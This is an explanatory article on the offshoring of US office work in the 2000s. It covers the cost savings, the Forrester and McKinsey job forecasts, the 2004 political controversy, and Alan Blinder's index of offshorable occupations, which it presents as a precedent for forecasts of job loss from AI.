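# Service offshoring in the 2000s as a precedent for white-collar job loss from AI

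## What the offshoring of office work was

Service offshoring is the movement of office work and other services from one country to another, usually from a rich country to one where wages are lower. American and British companies began offshoring in earnest around 2000, sending computer programming, telephone support, bookkeeping and insurance claims to India, the Philippines and a few other countries. Factory work had been moving abroad for decades, but office work had seemed safe. Forecasters soon warned that millions of white-collar jobs would move abroad too. Forecasters now give similar warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), often for the same occupations.

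Offshoring means moving work to another country, whether within the same firm or to a different one. Outsourcing means buying work from another firm, at home or abroad. The two overlap, and the OECD working paper *Offshoring, Reshoring, and the Evolving Geography of Jobs* (Broecke, 2024) distinguishes them by who employs the workers and where they are located.

| | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
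| **Same firm** | A company runs its own payroll office (neither) | American Express opens its own back office in India (offshoring) |
| **Another firm** | A US hospital pays a local firm to type up doctors' dictation (outsourcing) | The shipping company DHL hires Infosys, of Bangalore, to write and maintain its software (both) |

The dictation and American Express cases come from Dossani and Kenney's *Lift and Shift* (2003), an early study of the Indian back-office industry based on interviews with executives at 46 firms. The DHL case comes from Overby's *The Hidden Costs of Offshore Outsourcing* (2003), an article in CIO Magazine, a trade publication for heads of corporate IT.

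In *International Trade* (2004), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, found that offshoring had no commonly accepted definition. Some people used the word even when a company opened a new office abroad without cutting any staff at home. The Congressional Research Service, in *Offshoring (or Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Loss Among U.S. Workers*, defined offshoring as contracting with foreign businesses. That definition leaves out a firm's own foreign offices, which in 2003 were the largest part of the Indian industry.

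### What made it possible

Companies had tried sending clerical work abroad well before 2000. In the 1980s airlines flew used ticket stubs to Ireland or India for processing, and some Caribbean countries handled credit card paperwork. The amount of work sent abroad stayed small, partly because companies had to ship paper records. During the 1990s they put more of those records, such as claim forms, into computers and could then send them anywhere with a data line.

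Data transmission became much cheaper over the same period, and common standards such as the internet's TCP/IP protocols let an office in Bangalore work on the same files as one in Chicago. India began opening its state telephone monopoly to private companies in 1999, and within a few years the networks in its larger cities were close to those of rich countries in quality and price. *Overnight to India*, a 2000 article in the Journal of Accountancy, described American accounting firms that e-mailed work to India in the evening and had the results by morning.

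"Reengineering", a management fashion of the 1990s, had also accustomed American managers to listing every step in an office process and asking where someone could do it most cheaply. At first they often chose small Midwestern towns. Moving call centres and back offices there saved perhaps 20 to 30 percent, but the towns had few workers to hire. Dossani and Kenney treat the move to India as an extension of the same search for cheaper locations.

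Many US companies first hired Indian suppliers to fix the year-2000 problem. Much old software stored the year as two digits and would have misread 2000, so programmers had to find each date field in the code and expand the year to four digits. American programmers were scarce in the late 1990s and the deadline was fixed, so US companies turned to Indian firms, whose work reportedly pleased them. According to GAO, US purchases of computer and data-processing services from unaffiliated Indian companies rose from $8 million in 1997 to $133 million in 2000, then fell to $76 million in 2002.

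India also had a large supply of low-cost graduates. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software and service companies, put the number of students graduating in computing-related engineering at about 140,000 in 2003–04. Back-office firms instead hired graduates in commerce and social science, who had until then faced high unemployment. NASSCOM estimated the labour cost of an hour of back-office work at $3.10 in India and $21.50 in the United States.

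### How a firm moved a process

A business process is a whole service, such as settling a medical claim, and companies first had to break it into steps. In Dossani and Kenney's example, handling a customer complaint means understanding it, classifying it, deciding what to do, doing it, and checking afterwards that it worked. Different people in different places can do each step. The steps suited to offshoring were those where the worker had everything on a screen, could follow written rules and never met the customer. This is roughly what the economist Alan Blinder would later call impersonal services. Managers could not offshore a job that was 70 percent database research and 30 percent talking to clients unless they found a way to separate the two.

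Simple work was not always the easiest to move offshore. Dossani and Kenney noticed that fixing a complicated technical fault for a corporate client could be easier to move to India than answering a retail customer's simple query, because the retail call depended more on conversational skill.

Staff then had to write down each step clearly enough for a stranger to follow. For software support, this could mean a decision-tree script. Writing the steps down often revealed unnecessary ones, which managers dropped during the move, so some of the eventual saving did not come from lower wages in India. Software projects needed written specifications, and Barry-Wehmiller, a packaging manufacturer, spent about 100 hours writing them for a 1,000-hour project.

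Choosing an outside supplier could take six months to a year. The supplier's staff then came to the United States to learn the system beside the employees who ran it. During this handover, the client paid for both groups, including American rates for the visitors, and got little work from either. The managers Overby interviewed said the handover took three months to a year. Barry-Wehmiller at first tried to skip it by sending the specifications and relying on the telephone, which led to what its head of computing called "silly mistakes".

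Many firms began with a pilot on a small part of the work. A pilot could show whether the instructions made sense, but it was a poor guide to whether the new site could recruit, train and supervise people at full scale. Operations could grow quickly. One American PC maker opened an Indian call centre with 200 employees in June 2001 and had 3,200 in India by April 2003. Transferring the work took about a month for a simple outbound call centre and up to a year for complex back-office work.

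After that, someone in the home country still had to supervise the work. DHL had as many as 100 projects a year with an offshore component, and its managers audited the time sheets and invoices for each. Radio Shack sent work out at 4 p.m. and got it back at 10 the next morning, faster than its testers could check it. When the arrangement went well, companies tended to move more of the process offshore. One Indian office started by answering calls from prospective borrowers and later screened their loan applications, and General Electric's Indian operation came to employ 40 doctors to evaluate medical claims.

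### What an hour of programming cost

The sales pitch in 2003 was that an hour of programming cost $100 in the United States and $20 in Bangalore, which would save the client 80 percent. The Indian firm paid its programmer about $10 of the $20. Overby collected ranges for the extra costs from managers and consultants, from which one can calculate the net saving on a $100 hour.

The pitch left out the large cost of supplier staff who had to work at the client's offices in the United States, at American rates. Hank Zupnick, head of computing at GE Real Estate, said that 80 or 85 percent of the work had to happen offshore "or the numbers just don't work". With a fifth of the hours in America, the average hourly rate is $36 before the remaining costs, which are percentages added to it.

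| Item | Addition to contract | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths of hours at $20, one-fifth at $100 | – | 36.00 |
| Choosing a supplier, first travel | 1–10% | 0.36–3.60 |
| Handover and training | 2–3% | 0.72–1.08 |
| Layoffs: severance and retention pay | 3–5% | 1.08–1.80 |
| Lost productivity, staff turnover, language | 3–27% | 1.08–9.72 |
| Better specifications and testing | 1–10% | 0.36–3.60 |
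| Managing the contract | 6–10% | 2.16–3.60 |
| **Total** | **16–65%** | **41.76–59.40** |

That leaves a saving of 41 to 58 percent. Slow work in the first two years can account for twenty percentage points of the added costs, and staff turnover for only one or two. Telecoms reduced the saving a little further. Textron Financial spent $100,000 on a data line to India in 1998 and $10,000 a month to keep it running. The monthly charge comes to about $2 an hour if the 65,000 hours of work it was sending in 2003 were a year's worth.

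The saving depends heavily on the wages assumed. GAO put the American programmer's hourly wage at up to three times the Indian programmer's, while the sales pitch put it at five times. With wages of $60 and $20, the same calculation gives a saving of 23 to 46 percent. If half the team stays in the United States, as it did on some Barry-Wehmiller projects, the saving is at most 23 percent and could turn into a loss.

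Estimates of the savings from the period vary just as widely. *“Offshoring” Service Jobs* (Brainard and Litan, 2004) reports that the consulting firm McKinsey put the net saving at about 50 percent, against a wage gap that sometimes reached 80 or 90 percent. Dossani and Kenney concluded from their interviews that a well-run transfer saved at least 40 percent, but they could not verify this independently, and the executives they interviewed ran Indian offices for a living. Buyers tended to report smaller savings. United Technologies, which had a reputation for offshoring well, saved just over 20 percent. Network Computing reported that Deloitte Consulting found total labour savings of 10 to 15 percent for most US companies that outsourced to India. A survey of more than 5,000 executives by the research firm Ventoro, covered by IT World Canada, found an average saving of a little over 9 percent,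 or about 19 percent for projects that succeeded. Some of the variation may reflect the kind of work, since Dossani and Kenney studied call centres and back offices while Overby wrote about software. Still, a company offshoring software work would usually have been more realistic to expect savings of 20 percent than 80 percent.

### Frictions

The most common problem companies reported in a survey by the consulting firm A.T. Kearney was cross-border differences of culture and language, named by 80 percent, according to The New York Sun's *A ‘Shore’ Thing*. A lack of skills offshore and customer complaints were each named by 49 percent. Management-Issues's *Offshoring not a cost-costing panacea* describes an A.T. Kearney study of 42 multinationals. If that is the same survey, the 80 percent is about 34 companies.

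Zupnick complained that a good American programmer would tell a client that a request made no sense, while Indian programmers had been known to see the flaw and build the thing as ordered. American companies may have underestimated such cultural differences beforehand. In a 2006 survey reported by Duke Today, 68 percent of them called service quality a serious concern, but only 28 percent saw cultural differences as a significant risk.

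The time difference was useful for overnight work but a drawback for almost everything else. Call centres serving American customers during the American day ran through the Indian night and often stood idle by day. Independent Indian firms struggled to fill more than a shift and a half. Dossani and Kenney were told that staff turnover averaged 3.5 percent a month, or around 40 percent a year, although turnover at comparable workplaces in rich countries could exceed 100 percent.

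In a survey by the consultancy DiamondCluster, the share of buyers satisfied with their offshore suppliers fell from 79 to 62 percent in a year, and more than half had ended a contract early, Personnel Today reported in *Offshoring fails to keep the customer satisfied*. Dell moved some of its help lines back to the United States after customers objected.

Wages abroad also rose. A.T. Kearney's *Offshoring for Long-Term Advantage* (2007) acknowledged this but expected the cost advantage to last at least another 20 years. Area Development's *Lack of Skilled Labor — Not Costs — Top Reason for Offshoring* reports that by 2011 surveyed companies expected smaller savings than earlier respondents had, with some of the steepest drops in call centres and software. Broecke writes that the gap has narrowed further in recent years.

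### The industries at the other end

NASSCOM counted 106,500 people working in India's back offices and call centres for foreign customers in March 2002, and 171,500 a year later. These operations had revenue of about $2.4 billion in the second year. By then their employment had grown by more than 50 percent a year for three years, which implies roughly 50,000 people or fewer in early 2000. These figures exclude the older software-export business. Later in the decade, India's entire information technology industry employed less than 1 percent of the country's workforce, according to the International Labour Organization.

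The Philippine industry started later than India's and from a smaller base. International call-centre companies began opening there around 2000. In 2003 India had more people in this work than all its rivals combined, so the Philippines must have had fewer than 171,500. By 2025 the Philippine industry had about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). About 1.68 million of those workers were in call centres and business processing, and that number was still rising despite AI.

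### Why nobody counted the jobs

No US agency has produced a full count of the jobs that companies moved abroad. GAO told Congress this in a report that Nextgov covered in *Scant data on overseas outsourcing* (2005). Statisticians collect data on payments and payrolls separately. When an insurer closes its claims office and hires an Indian firm, the Commerce Department records an import and the Labor Department records fewer employees, but nothing links the two records. If the insurer keeps its American staff and does all its new hiring in India, US employment figures do not change.

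The Labor Department asked employers the reasons for mass layoffs. In 2003 they attributed 13,000 of 1.5 million layoffs, or 0.9 percent, to a move overseas, and most of those were in manufacturing. The survey covered only workplaces with at least 50 employees that laid off at least 50 people within five weeks, so it missed companies that laid off programmers a dozen at a time. Brainard and Litan add that firms were reluctant to admit to offshoring. By the third quarter of 2012 the survey was almost useless for measuring it. The Congressional Research Service reports that of more than 100,000 workers in extended mass layoffs that quarter, fewer than 1,600 lost their jobs because work moved, whether within the country or abroad. Under 1 percent of those, at most about 15 people, lost their jobs because work moved abroad.

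Trade figures were no better. For 2003 the United States recorded $420 million of business, professional and technical services bought from India, while India recorded $8.7 billion of similar services sold to the United States. GAO examined the gap in a second report, *International Trade* (2005). The American figure left out trade between related companies, such as General Electric's purchases from its own Indian subsidiary, and it missed some importers who were not on the government's mailing list. India counted the earnings of Indians working temporarily in the United States, which Indian officials thought might explain 40 to 50 percent of the difference. It also counted packaged software, which the United States treats as goods, and sales to American-owned firms in other countries. The Indian total therefore overstates the work that had left American offices, the American total understates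 it, and neither can be converted into a number of jobs. Congress paid for a two-year study in fiscal 2005, with instructions that began with defining offshoring, according to CRN's *Offshoring Data To Get Recrunched*.

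## The forecasts of 2002 to 2005 and the political alarm

With no official count, journalists and politicians relied on estimates from research firms, banks and academics. The most quoted came from Forrester, a technology research firm. In November 2002 it forecast that 3.3 million US service jobs would move abroad by 2015, and in May 2004 it raised the figure to 3.4 million. Gartner, a rival, made a forecast for computing jobs, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated how many jobs of all kinds had already moved abroad.

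Other researchers estimated how many jobs could move offshore, whether or not they ever did. Ashok Bardhan and Cynthia Kroll of the University of California, Berkeley, made such an estimate for the United States in 2003. The McKinsey Global Institute made one for the whole world in 2005, in *The emerging global labor market*, and also forecast how many jobs would actually move.

| Forecaster | Jobs | What the number covers | Period |
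|---|---|---|---|
| **Jobs moved** | | | |
| Forrester, 2002 | 3.3 million | US service jobs | By 2015 |
| Forrester, 2004 | 3.4 million | US service jobs | By 2015 |
| Gartner, 2003 | 500,000 | US computing jobs | By end of 2004 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2003 | Under 200,000 to 500,000, depending on who cites it | US jobs, including factory jobs | About three years to 2003 |
| McKinsey Global Institute, 2005 | 4.1 million | Service jobs from all rich countries | By 2008 |
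| **Jobs that could move** | | | |
| Bardhan and Kroll, 2003 | 14 million | 11% of all US jobs | No date |
| McKinsey Global Institute, 2005 | 161 million | 11% of the world's service jobs | No date |

### How the forecasters got their numbers

For the 2002 forecast, Forrester's analysts ranked 18 categories of service work on four factors related to offshoring. They assumed that a growing share of the jobs in each category would move abroad by 2005, 2010 and 2015. GAO described the weights they used as subjective. For the 2004 revision, the analysts surveyed companies, made four trips to India and rated each occupation again, asking, for example, how far companies had automated the work and whether the skills existed abroad. The total for 2015 rose only because the government had updated the employment figures used to calculate it. The forecast for the end of 2005 rose by about 40 percent,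 from 588,000 to 830,000 jobs.

Forrester estimated that 315,000 jobs had moved by the end of 2003, and expected the 830,000 to be 1.6 percent of the jobs in the occupations it covered. That implies about 52 million jobs in those occupations, so the full 3.4 million would be between 6 and 7 percent of them. According to Management Issues' *US jobs exodus accelerating*, 1.6 million of the 3.4 million would be in the "office" category and 542,000 in computing. The lost wages would come to $151 billion a year, or about $44,000 a job, compared with the roughly $36,000 that a full-time worker on the average American wage earned at the time.

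Goldman Sachs's estimate is harder to establish because sources report it differently. GAO, citing the bank's September 2003 report, gives fewer than 200,000 jobs moved to overseas affiliates. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives 300,000 to 500,000 jobs over three years, and Brainard and Litan, in *Services Offshoring, American Jobs, and the Global Economy*, give roughly half a million layoffs. Mankiw and Swagel (2006), in *The Politics and Economics of Offshore Outsourcing*, give 10,000 a month, or 360,000 over three years. The lowest figure may leave out work that companies sent to unrelated suppliers. Goldman included factory jobs, so none of these figures is an estimate for office work alone.

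The highest estimate of the time came from the economist Mark Zandi, who thought that 995,000 jobs had gone overseas between March 2001 and October 2003. Most of these were probably also factory jobs. *Offshoring in the Service Sector* (Garner, 2004), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City article, puts Zandi's estimate for service jobs at about 75,000 a year, or some 200,000 over the period.

The forecasters also disagreed about computing. Gartner, relying on conversations with suppliers and buyers, expected 500,000 computing jobs to move offshore by the end of 2004, almost three times Forrester's forecast for a year later. A computing trade association paid for a study by Global Insight, an economic forecasting firm, which estimated that offshoring eliminated 104,000 computing jobs between 2000 and 2003, very close to Forrester's 102,000. Deloitte thought that 850,000 US financial services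 jobs, or 15 percent of the industry, might move, but it had estimated the size of the American workforce from the size of the industry in Germany. GAO noted that all of these firms sold consulting services to companies.

Bardhan and Kroll looked for occupations that involved no face-to-face service, could be done over a computer network and reduced to a routine, and paid much less in countries with few barriers of language or culture. According to the Congressional Research Service, they found 49 such service occupations, from payroll clerks to software engineers. They called the 14 million jobs in them an "outer limit" and did not estimate how many would move abroad. Kroll later raised the figure to nearly 15 million in *State and Metropolitan Area Impacts of the Offshore Outsourcing of Business Services*. Blinder's first estimate of this kind, in 2006, was about twice as large.

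People often read such numbers as forecasts. The Center for American Progress, for example, listed the Berkeley figure after those of Forrester and Goldman Sachs and wrote that it "goes even further". But the McKinsey Global Institute expected that, by 2008, only about one in forty of the jobs that could be done offshore would be done there. It attributed this more to obstacles inside companies, such as managers' attitudes and operational problems, than to regulation. The Public Policy Institute of California found a similar gap in the United States, where the jobs that Forrester estimated had moved by 2003 were less than 2.9 percent of the jobs in occupations that companies could offshore.

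Some early evidence suggested that the Berkeley list had picked out weaker occupations. Garner found that the listed occupations lost 1.5 percent of their jobs between 2000 and 2002, while other occupations lost 0.3 percent. At the lower rate, those on the list would have lost about 37,000 jobs instead of 218,000. The difference of about 180,000 includes jobs lost in the dot-com crash, so it does not measure offshoring.

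### 260,000 jobs a year

Brainard and Litan describe Forrester's forecast as a rise from about 400,000 jobs in 2004 to 3.3 million in 2015, or about 260,000 a year. Forrester's revised figures, 830,000 jobs by 2005 and 3.4 million by 2015, give almost the same rate, 257,000 a year. Mankiw and Swagel put the rate at nearly 30,000 a month, or about 340,000 a year, but they treat the 3.4 million as additional to the 830,000 jobs gone by 2005, while Forrester's own announcement treats it as the total.

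The US economy loses far more jobs than that every year through ordinary churn. In 2002, according to GAO, gross job losses averaged 8 million a quarter, or 32 million over the year, and gross gains were nearly as large. The 260,000 would be 0.8 percent of those losses. Brainard and Litan used a narrower figure, the roughly 15 million Americans who lose a job involuntarily each year, and 260,000 is 1.7 percent of that. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, pointed out that 350,000 people claim unemployment insurance every week even when employment is growing well. At that rate, a year of offshoring at Forrester's forecast would equal about five days of claims.

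The comparison is fair as a guide to total employment, but it makes almost any single cause of job loss look small. New jobs offset most of those lost to churn. From 1993 to 2000 the economy lost an average of 30.3 million jobs a year and gained 32.9 million, a net gain of 2.6 million, and 260,000 is a tenth of that. Forrester also expected the losses to fall on particular occupations, whose workers might not easily find the same work elsewhere.

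IBM laid off James Fusco, a mainframe programmer in New Jersey, in May 2002, after handing Fusco's projects one after another to programmers in India and Canada (Lohr, 2004, *Many New Causes for Old Problem of Jobs Lost Abroad*, New York Times). Fusco found another job 18 months later, at lower pay. Factory workers who lost their jobs to imports could get federal retraining and financial help, but the Labor Department refused it to programmers because software was not a tangible "article". Fusco and others sued over the refusal.

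### The controversy of 2004

The forecasts might have attracted less attention in a better labour market. US employment peaked in February 2001 and fell by about 2 million over the next year or so. The economy was growing steadily again by the end of 2001, but a solid recovery in jobs came only around March 2004.

GAO tracked seven industries associated with offshoring, including telecommunications, computer systems design and accounting. Their employment fell by 695,000, or almost 10 percent, between the first quarter of 2001 and the third quarter of 2003, while total employment fell by 2 percent. Much of the fall was the end of a 1990s boom in some of these industries. Employment in computer systems design, for example, had grown by 11 percent a year. But the seven industries had about 5 percent of American jobs and accounted for a quarter of the net loss, so it was easy to suspect offshoring.

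Gregory Mankiw and Phillip Swagel counted references to outsourcing in four large newspapers and found fewer than 300 a year in 2002 and 2003, then more than 1,000 in 2004. The monthly number had already risen from about 20 to about 50 by January 2004. They took part in the events they go on to describe, Mankiw as chairman of President George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers and Swagel as its chief of staff.

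On Monday 9 February 2004 the council published its annual Economic Report of the President. In one paragraph, the council used the example of an American firm with an Indian call centre to argue that when a service costs less abroad, it makes more sense to import it. At the press conference Mankiw called outsourcing "probably a plus for the economy in the long run", then added that trade always causes dislocation and that workers would need help. Three reporters complained afterwards that there had been no news.

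The next morning the Los Angeles Times ran its story under the headline *Bush Supports Shift of Jobs Overseas*. The opening sentence mentioned "short-term pain and dislocation", but opponents of the president picked up the headline. That same day Democrats on Congress's Joint Economic Committee issued a press release titled *Despite Huge Jobs Deficit, Bush Supports Shift of American Jobs Overseas* (2004). On Wednesday the Washington Post quoted John Kerry, the front-runner for the Democratic presidential nomination, attacking the White House for wanting to "export more of our jobs overseas".

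Republicans also criticized Mankiw. A congressman from Illinois called for his resignation, and Dennis Hastert, the Speaker of the House, said that his ideas had "failed a basic test of real economics". Bush told a crowd in Pennsylvania that people were looking for work "because jobs have gone overseas" (Bumiller, 2004, *Bush Acts to Ease the Furor Over Jobs Shipped Abroad*). Mankiw wrote to Hastert that he regretted a "lack of clarity". Most economists who spoke up, including several who had served under Bill Clinton, agreed with what Mankiw had said.

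Kerry made offshoring a theme of the campaign and condemned "Benedict Arnold" companies, after the American general who defected to the British. In March 2004 he proposed to end a rule that let American companies postpone US tax on some of their foreign profits. Mankiw and Swagel objected that the proposal exempted goods sold in the country where a company made them, and that these local sales accounted for 65 percent of the output of American companies' foreign operations. Bush accused opponents of "economic isolationism". The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had advised its members to say "isolationism" instead of "protectionism" because the latter contains the word "protect".

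Lohr reported that 20 states had a total of 30 bills pending to limit the use of offshore contractors by state and local governments. Indiana had already withdrawn from a $15 million contract with an Indian company.

The critical publicity may have encouraged offshoring. When Forrester raised its forecast for 2005, three months after Mankiw's press conference, one of its analysts said that the political furor had made companies more aware of offshoring and its value. Newspaper interest fell after the November election but stayed above its level two years earlier.

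### Whether offshoring explained the weak job market

The second half of Mankiw and Swagel's paper reviews the evidence on whether offshoring caused the job losses of 2001 to 2004. They begin with the government's survey of mass layoffs, which from early 2004 to mid-2005 attributed 1.6 percent of lost jobs to moves abroad and 3.3 percent to moves within the United States. Because that survey missed so much, they rely more on trade figures.

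Charles Schultze of the Brookings Institution used the growth of service imports between 1997 and 2001 to estimate that they had eliminated 55,000 to 70,000 jobs a year. His highest estimate of jobs moved to companies' foreign affiliates was 180,000 a year, or 0.16 percent of private employment. Groshen, Hobijn and McConnell calculated how many workers it would have taken to produce America's net imports at home. The number was 2.4 percent of total employment in 2003, but it had grown more slowly since the recession than between 1997 and 2001, when employment was rising strongly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trade caused the slow recovery. Martin Baily and Robert Lawrence attributed most of the trade-related job losses to weak exports, which they traced to the strong dollar of the late 1990s.

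Mankiw and Swagel also cite evidence that companies hiring abroad tend to hire at home as well. In one study, an extra $10 of pay at a company's foreign operations was associated with an extra $18 at home. This supports their case less strongly, because the study covered manufacturers between 1982 and 1999, before most service offshoring, and a company that is doing well may hire everywhere. Their review also contains exceptions. In the 1990s, American multinationals in computer services added jobs more than three times as fast abroad as at home. Telemarketing, data entry and similar routine occupations lost more than 500,000 jobs between 1999 and 2003, about a third of the total, although it is unclear from the review how many of those went abroad.

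Even so, offshoring could explain the slump only if the estimates were far too low. Total employment fell by 2.6 million between early 2001 and the third quarter of 2003. Forrester thought that 315,000 jobs had moved offshore by the end of 2003. If all of them had left during the slump and no new jobs had replaced them, they would account for 12 percent of the fall. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of perhaps 3 percent by William Dickens of Brookings. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Off-Shoring* (2006), written by a panel with access to confidential company data, also found that service offshoring was "quite small" from 1998 to 2004 and that companies were much more likely to outsource to other American firms.

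None of this contradicts Forrester's forecast for 2015, since Forrester expected more than nine-tenths of the moves to come after 2003.

### Forrester's forecast after 2015

There is no official count for 2015 either. The best partial check is a study by the Hackett Group, a consulting firm, covered in Fortune's *Got a back-office job?* (2013). Using data on 4,700 companies with revenues above $1 billion, Hackett estimated that American and European companies together had moved an average of 365,000 white-collar jobs a year to cheaper countries since 2008 and would move about 265,000 in 2013.

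Forrester expected the pace to increase. According to the Congressional Research Service, it forecast that half of the 3.4 million jobs would leave in the first seven years after 2003 and half in the next five, or about 340,000 a year from the United States alone after 2010. Hackett's figure for 2013 is lower, even though it includes Europe, and it points to a slowdown. If two-thirds of the jobs in Hackett's average were American, which is only an assumption, the US rate was about 240,000 a year, close to Forrester's average of 260,000 but without the later acceleration. Hackett also left out smaller companies. Forrester's 3.4 million was probably too high as a count of jobs moved, but not absurdly so.

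Many people understood the number as a forecast of how many fewer office jobs America would have, and by that measure it was much further off. The occupations that Blinder rated most offshorable lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in a decade, according to a 2019 New York Times article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019). A company can move work to India while other employers at home hire people for the same job.

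## Blinder's index of offshorable jobs and how it fared

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought both sides in the 2004 controversy had misjudged offshoring. Politicians had exaggerated its extent so far, since well under a million US service jobs had gone abroad. The economists who defended Mankiw treated it as ordinary trade and, in his view, missed how large it would become. Like Bardhan and Kroll, Blinder tried to work out which jobs could move, and in 2007 he published a score for each occupation. Twelve years later, another economist compared the scores with subsequent changes in employment.

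### Delivery, not skill

Economists traditionally assumed that countries could trade anything that fitted in a box, but not services. Blinder (2006), in *Offshoring*, an essay for the magazine Foreign Affairs, argued that digital communications had made this assumption obsolete, because workers could now deliver some services electronically over a long distance with little or no loss of quality. Blinder called these services impersonal, and gave taking airline reservations as an example. He called other services, such as child care and nursing, personal.

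This distinction has little to do with education. Taxi drivers and airline pilots have to be in the vehicle, while typists and securities analysts can send their work electronically. Blinder therefore doubted the usual advice that workers in rich countries could protect themselves by getting more schooling. He also expected more jobs to become offshorable as communications improved. In a longer version of the essay, *Fear of Offshoring* (2005), he mentioned that someone in Indiana monitored his burglar alarm, and asked why it could not be someone in India.

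Blinder did not expect mass unemployment. About 2 million Americans worked on farms in both 1810 and 2006, but farming's share of the workforce fell from 84 percent to under 2 percent as other people found other work. Blinder expected something similar for office work. Offshorable jobs would remain in rich countries, but their shares of the workforce would "shrink dramatically". He also thought Forrester's forecast seemed low.

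Blinder made a first guess at the number of jobs at risk by going through US employment at the end of 2004 sector by sector. He judged that nearly all of the 14.3 million manufacturing jobs could move offshore, but that the 7.6 million in construction and mining could not. The 22 million government jobs would stay for political reasons, and most of the 15.6 million retail jobs required someone to be in the shop. That left 73.6 million jobs in other private services. Blinder estimated that two or three times as many service jobs as manufacturing jobs were at risk, or 28 to 42 million. With manufacturing included, the total was 42 to 56 million, or roughly 30 to 40 percent of all US jobs.

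The top of that range is hard to reconcile with Blinder's own comments on each sector. He thought that health, education, leisure and "other services" were mostly safe, and they accounted for 35 million of the 73.6 million jobs. The low estimate of 28 million would require almost three-quarters of the remaining 38.6 million jobs to be offshorable, and the high estimate of 42 million would require all of them and several million more from retail or the mostly safe sectors.

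Some readers took the number as a forecast, as with the Berkeley estimate. *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), a reply from the technology policy think tank ITIF, summarised Blinder's thesis as a claim that one in three American jobs would likely go overseas.

### How Blinder built the index

The 2006 guess relied on industries, and an industry contains many kinds of work. A hospital employs nurses, who have to be there, and people who process insurance claims, who do not. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, therefore started again with occupations. The main source was O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks and activities of each occupation. Blinder and a research assistant, Yanliang Miao, read the descriptions for 817 occupations and asked up to three questions about each:

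1. Does the worker need to be physically close to a specific US location? If so, as with dentists and farmers, the job is highly non-offshorable (Category IV).
2. If not, does the worker need to be close to the rest of the work unit? If not, as with editors and programmers, the job is highly offshorable (Category I).
3. If the worker does need to be with the unit, does the unit have to be in the United States? A factory worker must be in the factory, but the factory can be in China, so the job is offshorable (Category II). If the unit must stay, the job is non-offshorable (Category III).

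| Category | Index | Occupations | Workers, 2004 | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Highly offshorable | 76–100 | 59 | 8.2 million | 6% |
| II. Offshorable | 51–75 | 151 | 20.7 million | 16% |
| III. Non-offshorable | 26–50 | 74 | 8.8 million | 7% |
| IV. Highly non-offshorable | 0–25 | 533 | 92.6 million | 71% |

Blinder and Miao then scored each occupation in the first three categories within its category's range. Computer programmers and data entry keyers got 100, medical transcriptionists 95, bookkeeping clerks 84 and accountants 72. The scores only rank occupations by how offshorable they are, and Blinder warned against reading them as probabilities or supposing that data entry was 5 percent more offshorable than transcription.

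Blinder scored the occupations without a formula. He looked for activities that suggest personal contact in O*NET, which rates the importance of 41 standard activities in each occupation from 0 to 100. Two of his worked examples show how much judgement this took.

| | Financial analysts | Sales managers |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with computers | 92 | 85 |
| Establishing and maintaining relationships | 84 | 84 |
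| Selling or influencing others | 62 | 78 |
| Assisting and caring for others | 40 | 49 |
| Working directly with the public | 28 | 74 |
| **Blinder's index** | **76** | **26** |

Financial analysts spend their time on spreadsheets and forecasts, while sales managers resolve customer complaints and direct sales staff. Blinder put the analysts at the very bottom of Category I and the managers at the very bottom of Category III. But according to O*NET, relationships matter equally in both jobs, and the two differ widely only in dealing with the public. Someone who thought analysts needed to know their clients in person could reasonably have scored them as much less offshorable.

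Some occupations were too mixed for a single score. Some customer service representatives work entirely by telephone, while others travel to meet customers. Blinder split these representatives equally among his four categories, and did the same with general office clerks and a miscellaneous group of office workers. The quarters he classed as highly offshorable account for about 1.3 million of the 8.2 million jobs in that category, or about a sixth.

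Blinder also assumed that existing tools such as video conferencing would improve steadily over "a decade or two", without breakthroughs. He therefore put college teachers in Category IV, although a lifelike hologram of a professor in Bangalore might one day teach economics at Princeton.

### From 22 to 29 percent

To turn the ranking into a number of jobs, Blinder offered three possible minimum scores for counting a job as offshorable.

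| Definition | Lowest score | Occupations | Jobs | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 51 | 210 | 28.9 million | 22.2% |
| Moderate | 37 | 240 | 33.4 million | 25.6% |
| Aggressive | 26 | 284 | 37.8 million | 29.0% |

The conservative definition just includes paralegals and just excludes travel agents and file clerks. Blinder thought it too strict, and his own best guess was that 26 to 29 percent of jobs were offshorable. But more than half of the 4.4 million jobs that the aggressive definition adds to the moderate one belong to stock clerks and shipping clerks, who handle physical goods, which seems hard to do from abroad without moving the warehouse.

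The percentages also include factory work. Production occupations in Blinder's appendix account for about 8.9 million of the 28.9 million jobs that are offshorable under the conservative definition. Excluding them leaves about 20 million jobs, or 15 percent of US employment. That is a better figure to compare with forecasts about office work, although it still includes some engineers and laboratory staff.

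### Whether other people would agree

Blinder knew that his expectations could bias his subjective scores for occupations, so he tried two checks. One was a mechanical index based on five O*NET attributes that suggest personal contact. Each attribute has a rating for importance (*I*) and for the level of skill required (*L*), and Blinder added up *I*^(2/3) × *L*^(1/3) across the five. The higher the total, the harder the job should be to offshore. For "assisting and caring for others", child care workers have ratings of 84 and 65, which adds 77 to their total, while data entry keyers have ratings of 4 and 9, which adds 5.

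The mechanical ranking barely resembled Blinder's, with a rank correlation of 0.16 across 259 occupations (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). Telemarketers were eighth on his list but 208th on the mechanical one, probably because selling counts as personal contact even over the telephone. Blinder concluded that mechanical rankings were unreliable, and in this case he was surely right. He acknowledged that a sceptic could use the same result against his own scores.

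For the other check, Blinder hired a human resources professional to score the occupations without seeing his work. The two agreed on whether an occupation was offshorable at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73 percent. Blinder reports a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.79, but applying his formula to his own counts gives 0.44. Among the 202 occupations that both considered offshorable, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.38. Another careful scorer would therefore have found a broadly similar number of offshorable occupations but put quite different ones near the top.

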